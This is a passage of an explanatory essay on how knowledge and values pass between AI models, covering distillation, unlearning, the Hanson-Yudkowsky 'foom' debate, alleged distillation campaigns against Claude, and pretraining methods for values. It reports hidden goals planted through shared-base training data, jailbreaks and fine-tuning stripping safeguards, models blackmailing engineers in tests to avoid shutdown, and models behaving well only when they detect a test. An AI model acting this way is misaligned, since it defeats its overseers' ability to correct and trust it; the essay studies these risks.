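where α sets how much of the old model to replace and β scales the noise. More damage gave more resistance to relearning but required more training to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60–80% of the computation. The results were less impressive for Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The method made knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons harder to recover, but the model's score on a general exam fell by nearly 5%, and some other methods achieved a similar balance. The researchers suspect that they had done too little distillation to repair the damage.

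### Two effects of the starting point

A subliminal student acquires a trait that its training data never mentions, while a fresh student fails to acquire a skill that its teacher still has. The difference comes largely from their starting weights. Many sets of weights can produce the same outputs, and training tends to find one near its starting point. The subliminal student starts where its teacher started, so the small changes that reproduce the teacher's outputs resemble the changes the teacher made. The fresh student's units are arranged differently, so it has to find its own way to produce those outputs, and nothing in them leads it to the weights that preserve the teacher's Korean.

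The student has to start from new random weights that are different from the teacher's. The teacher and student digit readers started from the same random weights, and the ability to read digits passed from one to the other.

A fresh start does not remove traits that the teacher still displays. If a teacher praises owls whenever someone asks about animals, any student trained on those answers can learn to do the same. In the arithmetic experiments, one suppressed teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and its student resisted relearning less than students of better-suppressed teachers. Lee and colleagues tested skills rather than hidden preferences, so the evidence that a different start blocks subliminal traits comes mainly from the failed transfers between base models.

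### Checking ancestry as well as data

A developer who trains a student model on another model's output therefore needs to know which model wrote it and whether the two share a base. If they do, filtering the text for bad content is not enough. The developer should also test the student with both the system prompt used in training and other prompts, and examine its weights if possible. This applies even when a company uses an earlier version of its own model as the teacher, which is a useful remedy for forgetting. If the models have different bases, filtering protects better, though Draganov and colleagues' result means that the protection is incomplete.

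Unlearning requires a different check, because a model that has lost dangerous knowledge can refuse the same questions as one that has only stopped showing it. Useful evidence includes a record that the model was rebuilt from new weights and a relearning test, in which the developer trains a copy on the forbidden subject and measures how quickly the skill returns.

Ancestry also matters for security. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that an attacker could give a model a hidden goal and use it to write training data that others would find useful. If they fine-tuned the same base model on that data, their model might acquire the goal. Open-weight models make this easier, because an attacker can use the same base as the intended victims. Hollinsworth thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest companies.

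Records of a model's ancestry are often incomplete. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A match that close is a good reason to ask both companies whether the models share ancestry before using one to check or teach the other, though it does not prove that they do.

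## Does shareable knowledge spread capability or concentrate it?

A lead in AI may not last long if developers can copy what a rival's system has learned. If they can't, a project that gets slightly ahead might keep its gains to itself and widen its lead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself, within weeks or even hours, until it was far more capable than anything else.

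### Content or architecture

In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson defended Lenat's view that architecture is overrated and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. By "content", Hanson meant both facts and anything inside a system that helps it attend to the right things. If intelligence rests mostly on content, a clever new design gives its owner only a modest advantage, because the system still needs a huge stock of content that no small team can produce alone. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats.

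Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge to import. He proposed replacing every English name in a system with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc could still follow its rules, but nothing in it would connect the string that used to read "cup" with any actual cup. Hanson objected that people couldn't converse either if every word they heard or spoke became a random string. The objection is fair for conversation, but such a person could still pick up a cup and drink from it.

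In "Permitted Possibilities, and Locality", Yudkowsky argued that learned content would not transfer between AI systems. A programmer in 2008 could get raw data off the shelf, such as records of chess games, but not what another program had learned from them, because AI designs differed too much. Even two AIs with the same code, seeing their first apple together, would form separate concepts of it, and their thoughts would then be "effectively written in a different language". With cheap computing, it would be easier to share the data and let each system learn for itself than to transfer what one had learned. Improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to pass on. Only AIs that could do AI research could adapt them to another design, and one AI would probably have "foomed" before many reached that level.

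Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that most technologies begin in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail, for example, once looked like serious options. He argued that academic researchers can go their own way, but commercial developers try to match standards so that they can use one another's work. He expected groups that shared improvements to beat loners who started from scratch.

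Yudkowsky argues that when one project is slightly ahead of another, each improvement helps the leader make the next one while the rival gets nothing, so a small head start can become an unbeatable lead. Hanson expects the two projects to soon adopt most of each other's improvements and speed up together. In an earlier post, he had listed leaks of information, shared standards and reliance on outside suppliers among the things that limit a winner's advantage. Yudkowsky accepted the list, but put more weight on how much a system's output could help improve the system itself.

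### What the record supports

People who have revisited the debate disagree about who was right. Cyc is the easiest point to settle, and Yudkowsky judged it more accurately than Hanson did, since leading AI models do not rely on its knowledge. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind.

Hanson's broader claim has held up better, since language models learn from trillions of human-written words. But he also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and language models have come much closer to that than he expected. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that a good design can work without human knowledge. Hanson thought a program for one game was very weak evidence about general intelligence.

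AI designs have converged, as Hanson predicted. Most leading language models are now transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The same design works for speech and pictures, so an improvement to it can help many developers at once. Developers also publish their methods in papers and share training data and the weights of open models. Anyone with access to a closed model can collect its outputs.

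A model's internal knowledge is much harder to share, because developers cannot usefully average the weights of separately trained language models or easily translate one model's internal states into another's. They usually train a major new model from scratch instead of importing what an old one learned. This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted. The best counterargument is that two language models trained on much the same text have little to gain from sharing. Joining a vision network to a language model works well, perhaps because each has learned things the other has not.

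Distillation partly bears out both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions. It moves skills between different designs, as Hanson's account requires, but the student model has to learn them again from text, as Yudkowsky would have expected. People also arrange the transfer, rather than AIs trading knowledge among themselves.

Who can use shared content also depends on computing power. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind of roughly human ability. Hanson gave more weight to computing power. Training a leading model now requires enormous amounts of it, which makes a sudden lead by a small team less likely but also limits what most people can do with a published method. A few rich companies can therefore keep the means to build a leading model even if knowledge of how to build one spreads widely.

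### Copying a rival through its chatbot

A company with enough computing power can try to catch up by distilling a competitor's model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
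|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly got it through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which would give a student model the steps as well as the result. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

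Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

The US government has since backed the accusation. In September 2026, three security agencies issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and they also name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. K3 is an open-weight model, so if the claim is true, some of a closed model's skills are now in a file anyone can download.

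According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Chinese officials defended distillation to US officials in July, calling it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

Some of this work is public. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found researchers describing their use of American models. In one 2024 project, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

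### How much did copying contribute?

The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement". A US official told Reuters distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too.

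The scale of the campaigns is a poor guide to the importance of distillation, though the agencies rely partly on it. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. Coding sessions can be much longer, but even ten times as much text would be only about 2%. The exchanges therefore cannot have supplied most of these models' knowledge.

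The exchanges could still have made a large difference late in training. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics exam by training it on only 1,000 worked solutions. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could include many times that number, although they are far fewer than the 800,000 examples it used to train smaller models on R1's outputs. DeepSeek also allegedly used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, in which grades containing very little text can guide a model through a long period of practice.

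The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 cannot explain how good R1 was when it first appeared.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which analysed the US response in spring 2026 and supported sanctions, acknowledged that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company. The campaigns' size and persistence are good evidence that the companies found the data useful, but measuring how useful would require training the same model with and without it.

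### The response in Washington and Beijing

Distillation is legal, and American developers regularly use it on their own models. The dispute is about collecting a competitor's outputs without permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of service. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing US laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably too weak to stop large, state-linked campaigns.

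The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Lobby News, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0. Just Security explains that the government would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible. It would publish their names and decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. The president could also freeze their property but would not have to, which leaves room to bargain with a company that stops.

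The version of the bill introduced in the U.S. Congress treats training that a model's owner has authorised as legitimate research. The Center for Data Innovation still thinks the bill defines model extraction too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Companies write those terms, so they would have considerable influence over what counts as an attack.

In June the House Rules Committee received the text again as a proposed amendment. The bill had still not become law by 15 November, when Sophie Hansen (2026) argued in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that Congress should pass it to give the United States more time to develop its models safely.

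The White House has moved faster, but it has mostly issued warnings. On 23 April, its science office promised in a memo to share information with AI companies and consider ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote that the release of Kimi K3 in July had compressed a year's worth of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 23 July that sanctions would be "on the table" where distillation became theft.

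By mid-October, though, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Fear of retaliation may be one reason. Martindale reported in September that China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models (2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). On 16 November, Washington instead announced further limits on chip sales.

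Reuters points out that distillation could weaken chip limits by letting Chinese developers build on work done with American chips. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, so the limits restrict it too. Both can be true, because a student model needs less computing power than its teacher did but still needs some.

Companies have also tried to make copying harder. Zhou reports that Anthropic now prevents users from altering a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Honest customers flagged by mistake could then get worse answers without knowing why. Martindale notes that distillers can get around these measures by buying conversations from third parties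 and never contacting the model. Developers could spot more campaigns by comparing records, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about competition law has limited this.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. On its face, this supports Hanson. Rivals have quickly matched the abilities of the best models, whether by distilling those models, reading published research or making the same discoveries independently.

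A short delay does not guarantee a small lead, however. Roughly,

lead = speed of progress × delay before others catch up.

A four-month delay currently gives the leader four months' worth of progress. If AI progress became ten times faster and others still took four months to catch up, the leader would be ahead by as much progress as now takes 40 months. If copying also became ten times faster, the leader would be ahead by the same amount of progress as today. Yudkowsky's "foom" would be over within weeks, before a rival four months behind could respond. The four-month estimate is therefore evidence against a runaway lead under current conditions, but it does not rule one out if AI begins to improve itself much faster than people can copy it.

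The lag also covers only models that outsiders can test. A company that uses a stronger model internally has a longer lead than the public comparison shows, and its rivals cannot distill that model because they have no access to it. If distillation became a serious threat, companies would have a reason to keep their best models private for longer. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation may therefore spread the abilities of existing models widely while leaving the next advance to the few companies that can afford it.

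### Is it safer for many to hold a capability, or few?

Anthropic warns that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. It presents no test of this claim, but the claim is plausible because a student model learns from the answers its developer collects. A company that asks only for computer code will collect few refusals to help with weapons. DeepSeek allegedly asked for rewordings of politically sensitive answers, which suggests that a distiller can also choose its own limits. The student's developer may add good safeguards, but it has to do so separately.

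Open weights make the problem harder, because a user can remove safeguards by training the model further. Hanson wanted AI developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their systems caused. That requirement would be difficult to apply to a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded and altered.

But wide access also has safety benefits. It makes it harder for a single company or government to use AI to dominate everyone else, the danger Hanson thought leaks and shared standards would reduce. It also lets outsiders study how models work. Researchers used open models such as OLMo and Qwen to find out how facts enter a network's weights and how hidden traits pass to a student model, most of which they could not have done through a chatbot.

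Whether it is more dangerous to spread a capability or concentrate it depends on the capability. If one person could use a model to cause a catastrophe, every additional holder adds risk, and others having the same model may not help the victims. If the danger is that one group could overpower the rest, additional holders reduce it. Many skills carry both dangers. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, but if only one government had it, that government could break into everyone else's. Delaying the spread of such a model by a few months is useful if the first holders use the time to help others repair the flaws.

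This is also why Hansen's argument for stopping distillation is incomplete. A longer delay would give American companies more time to make their models safe, but it would also increase their lead over everyone else, and they could use that lead for purposes other than safety.

Yudkowsky doubted that sharing would protect people even if it worked as Hanson hoped. AIs that traded improvements could all advance together, but human brains could not adopt those improvements. He compared humanity in such an economy to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot use new technology. Hanson thought AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep peace among themselves, and that these would still protect people. Yudkowsky thought people would be safe only if the AIs wanted to help them.

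## Can values be taught along with knowledge?

Living safely with very capable AI systems depends on the systems' values as well as their knowledge. Developers usually teach the two separately. They first pretrain a model on text that includes lies, threats and instructions for making weapons, then train it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, think this order is a historical accident. Early models could do so little that researchers concentrated on making them more capable. When models became powerful enough to cause harm, developers added safety training to their existing procedure. Aydin and colleagues compare the result to "lipstick on a pig". Cleverly written prompts, known as jailbreaks, can get around the safety training, and a company can accidentally weaken it by fine-tuning the model for an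 innocent purpose.

Values taught late can sometimes last. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that training at OpenAI on realistic scenarios improved behaviour beyond the subjects covered in training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

### Model raising

Aydin and colleagues want to teach values from the start by rewriting the text used in pretraining. They would frame it in the first person, for example by putting the words "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" before the text of the novel. They hope this would give the model a single "I" to fall back on, instead of a mixture of all the authors in its training data.

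They would also present facts as lived experience. For example, the biography of a scientist who faked data would include a reader's thoughts about the harm the fraud did. Scripted conversations would cast the "I" as a pupil, friend or grandchild. The material would run from simple definitions of honesty, through historical cases of corruption, to dilemmas in medicine and law. The text would reflect the chosen values from the first token.

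Nobody could rewrite trillions of words by hand, so an existing language model would do the rewriting. Such a model can be jailbroken, but Aydin and colleagues point out that no attacker would be talking to it while it worked. Even without an attacker, faults in the model's own judgement could affect every page it rewrites. Companies may also prefer a neutral base model that they can adapt to many products. Aydin and colleagues reply that a model that was not deliberately given values is not neutral, because it has absorbed whatever values its training text contained.

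Their article reports no experiments, though researchers have since tested some of its ideas.

### Learning what is bad without imitating it

An important precursor is Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They compared five ways of using human preferences during pretraining, in small models with 124 million parameters. The best was conditional training. A separate model first scores each piece of text by how well it fits people's preferences. Ordinary pretraining increases ln p(text), whereas conditional training increases

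ln p(text | score).

The model still learns to predict offensive text, but it learns to connect that text with a low score. When people use the model, they ask for text with a high score.

Across three tasks, models satisfied human preferences much better when those preferences were applied during pretraining than when ordinary pretraining was followed by fine-tuning with feedback, and they did just as well on other tasks. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) concludes that developers should apply preferences during pretraining but leave the unwanted content in the data.

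### Leaving dangerous facts out

Removing the content works better for dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological weapons. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

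O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of questions about relevant but relatively harmless biology. Choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was unaffected.

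The effects of filtering also lasted through later training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the filtered models still resisted learning it. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, but fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective. The same fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous material.

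However, a filtered model could answer a dangerous question if its input included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence withstood such a passage combined with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much for a determined attacker. They think the attacker's larger obstacle may be finding good training data.

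Filtering training data is less reliable for shaping behaviour than for limiting knowledge. When earlier researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, some of their models became easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to help a criminal. If they are right, filtering can prevent a model from learning particular facts but is not enough to give it good values.

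### Stories about good and bad machines

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added text instead. They used O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model as a baseline and trained others of the same size. For two of these models, about 1% of the training text was machine-written stories, news reports and papers about AI systems facing a temptation, such as a chance to avoid being shut down. The AI systems behaved well in one model's texts and badly in the other's.

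The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of similar situations. They had written the added documents around one set of questions, drawn mostly from articles. A second set, from textbooks, had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
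| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and the textbook results show that the model had not just memorised answers. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one.

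The good examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. They also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave more widely. And a model's choice between two written options is weak evidence of what it would do on a real task.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test of this last point in a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers used about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. On Tice and colleagues' questions, good examples still helped and bad ones still hurt, though less than before. In most tests of ordinary conversation, the two kinds of document led to similar behaviour. When the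 models acted as agents, their behaviour did not differ significantly on average whether they had been given good examples, bad examples or none. The researchers suggest that either kind of document may make safety problems more prominent to the model, so that it later learns good behaviour more efficiently.

### A direct test of model raising

Three of the five people who proposed model raising tested parts of it with a larger team. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of their pretraining documents. A language model wrote each reflection, commenting on the document based on a written set of values. A special marker came before each reflection, and the same marker later introduced the chatbot's replies to users.

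To test whether timing mattered, researchers trained one model on reflections spread throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only near the end. Both had 3 billion parameters and the same fine-tuning. In moral dilemmas outside the training data, the first model made the risky choice about 19 percentage points less often. It also scored about 14 points higher on hard questions about the written values. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, these advantages were only about 4 and 7 points, so they may grow with model size.

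The first-person wording of the reflections also mattered. On questions about the values, smaller models trained on third-person reflections did little better than those given ordinary pretraining. Most of the advantage in moral dilemmas also disappeared unless fine-tuning used the same voice as the reflections.

The early reflections protected against jailbreaks no better than the late ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of them got worse, though the early models kept their lead on values. The success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples reversed nearly all of the decline, so even models taught values early still needed safety examples during fine-tuning.

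Other results on timing differ. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After fine-tuning, the rates of bad choices were 15.2% and 13.2%, respectively. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models resisted later damage best when safety training began after 20% or 60% of pretraining, if they generated text in a standard way. Starting at the first token was best only with a generation method that steers the model towards safer text.

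| Proposal for model raising | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| First-person perspective | Helped in small models, but only as short comments on ordinary documents |
| Lived experience | Mostly untested; the comments react to documents but do not tell of experiences |
| Social interaction during pretraining | Only proposed |
| Ordered material | Only proposed for values; fixed easy-to-hard orders have brought little gain in language learning |
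| Values from the first token | Better than late teaching in Minder and colleagues' dilemmas and on their questions about the written values, but not against jailbreaks; mixed results in other studies |

First-person wording alone may not be enough to teach a model values. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes fine-tuning three models on the same sentences in different settings. Sentences presented as a model's own replies changed the models' later judgements by 6.4 to 8.2 points more than the same sentences presented as a record of the model's thoughts.

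### Values written as rules

Model raising leaves values spread through the weights, where nobody can inspect them directly. Drechsler and Plump propose writing some values as rules that a program can check. Each rule has a priority, and some rules are strict. To choose between two actions, the program finds the highest priority at which one breaks more rules than the other, and picks the action that breaks fewer.

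In their main example, an attacker asks where somebody is:

| Action | Protection of life (priority 100) | Truthfulness (priority 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Broken | Kept |
| Give false information | Kept | Broken |

The actions first differ at priority 100, so the program chooses the lie without anyone having written an exception that permits lying to save a life. It also records that the lie broke the rule on truthfulness. If two actions break the same number of rules at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide, and a person can step in.

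But the program works only with the description it receives. If another part of the system wrongly classifies the attacker as a friend, neither answer seems to endanger anyone. Truthfulness is then the highest-priority rule on which the answers differ, so the program reveals the person's location even though it has applied every rule correctly. Adding the privacy rule would not change its choice, because privacy has a priority of only 40. The program also compares only the actions it is given. Refusing to answer would satisfy both rules in the table and rank above either answer, but the program cannot add that option itself.

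Drechsler and Plump recognise that any guarantee depends on the description. Turning a messy conversation into a list of true-or-false statements requires much of the common sense that Cyc's builders spent decades writing down. A language model could do the translation, but then the guarantee would depend on the model's judgement.

Written rules make mistakes easier to find. In Drechsler and Plump's demonstration, non-discrimination is a strict rule, which comes before any rule that isn't strict. Protection of life isn't strict, so the program would endanger a life to avoid discriminating, even though life has the highest number. Anyone who reads the code can see this and change it. Drechsler and Plump also suggest using the checked decisions as training examples, but a model trained on them would only tend to follow the rules, so the checking program would still be needed to guarantee that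 it did.

### Constitutions that models learn

Some developers write down a model's values in ordinary language and train the model on the text, as Anthropic did with *Claude's Constitution* (2026). People can read and revise it like a set of rules, but no program enforces it. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because Claude learned from human text. The constitution can therefore refer to honesty without defining every case, much as a skill file can leave out what is obvious.

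A text about values can affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of values, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could still end up with different values, because a few well-chosen examples of behaviour can fit several motives, and the earlier documents influenced which one the model learned.

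Anthropic had a practical reason to try this. Its *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. It also reports that most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, and that the good behaviour this taught did not carry over reliably to tasks with software tools.

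However, training examples that conflict with a constitution can override it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a charter for dispatching trading ships and trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about it. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

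The model also had trouble applying rules it had only read about. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but never involved two of its seven clauses. The model followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of leading AI companies.

### What a child brings to moral learning

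Aydin and colleagues compare model raising to bringing up a child, but warn against relying too much on the comparison. They argue that people are the only general intelligences anyone has raised.

A child has needs and feelings before moral lessons begin. A toddler who hits a friend sees the friend cry, may lose a playmate for the afternoon, and has to face the same friend the next day. A language model in pretraining has nothing at stake. If the next word in a story is "sorry", the model's error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that word, and this formula is the same whether or not the character means the apology.

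Aydin and colleagues recognise that people learn empathy and trust by taking part in relationships, but their scripted conversations don't let the model do so, because nothing it predicts can change the grandfather's next line. Reinforcement learning comes closer because the model's actions have consequences, but those consequences are usually scores, which a model can raise without caring about anyone.

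A child also remains the same person from one lesson to the next. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) looked for a similarly stable self in the open model OLMo by asking about its inner life in five ways. The rate at which the model denied having one varied across the five by 0.4 percentage points before training and by 43.2 after four trillion tokens. This supports Aydin and colleagues' view that ordinary pretraining does not form a single "I", but it is not evidence that rewriting the training text would.

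A developer has some advantages over a parent. A developer can copy a model, try a different lesson on each copy, and return to an earlier version if a lesson goes wrong. But a careful upbringing does not guarantee a good adult, so even training that closely resembled childhood would not be enough to make a model safe.

### Checking what the pupil has learned

Turing expected the teacher to know little about what was happening inside the machine. Asking the machine can produce misleading answers, as Baines and colleagues' experiment shows. The model that had switched to profit could still recite the charter, and its answers expressed a preference for following rules over making money about as often as those of the model that followed the charter. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, models quoted the charter in their written reasoning but then chose profit.

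A better test makes good behaviour expensive. Baines and colleagues raised the price of the ship that the charter required. The model trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing that ship at about the same rate, while the model trained with 2% conflicting examples chose it less and less. This difference was not visible in conversation.

Relearning tests can reveal dangerous knowledge, but values are harder to check. A model may behave well only when it detects a test. OpenAI says that training on documents about AI safety might make models better at recognising such tests, so their scores could improve even if their behaviour elsewhere stayed the same.
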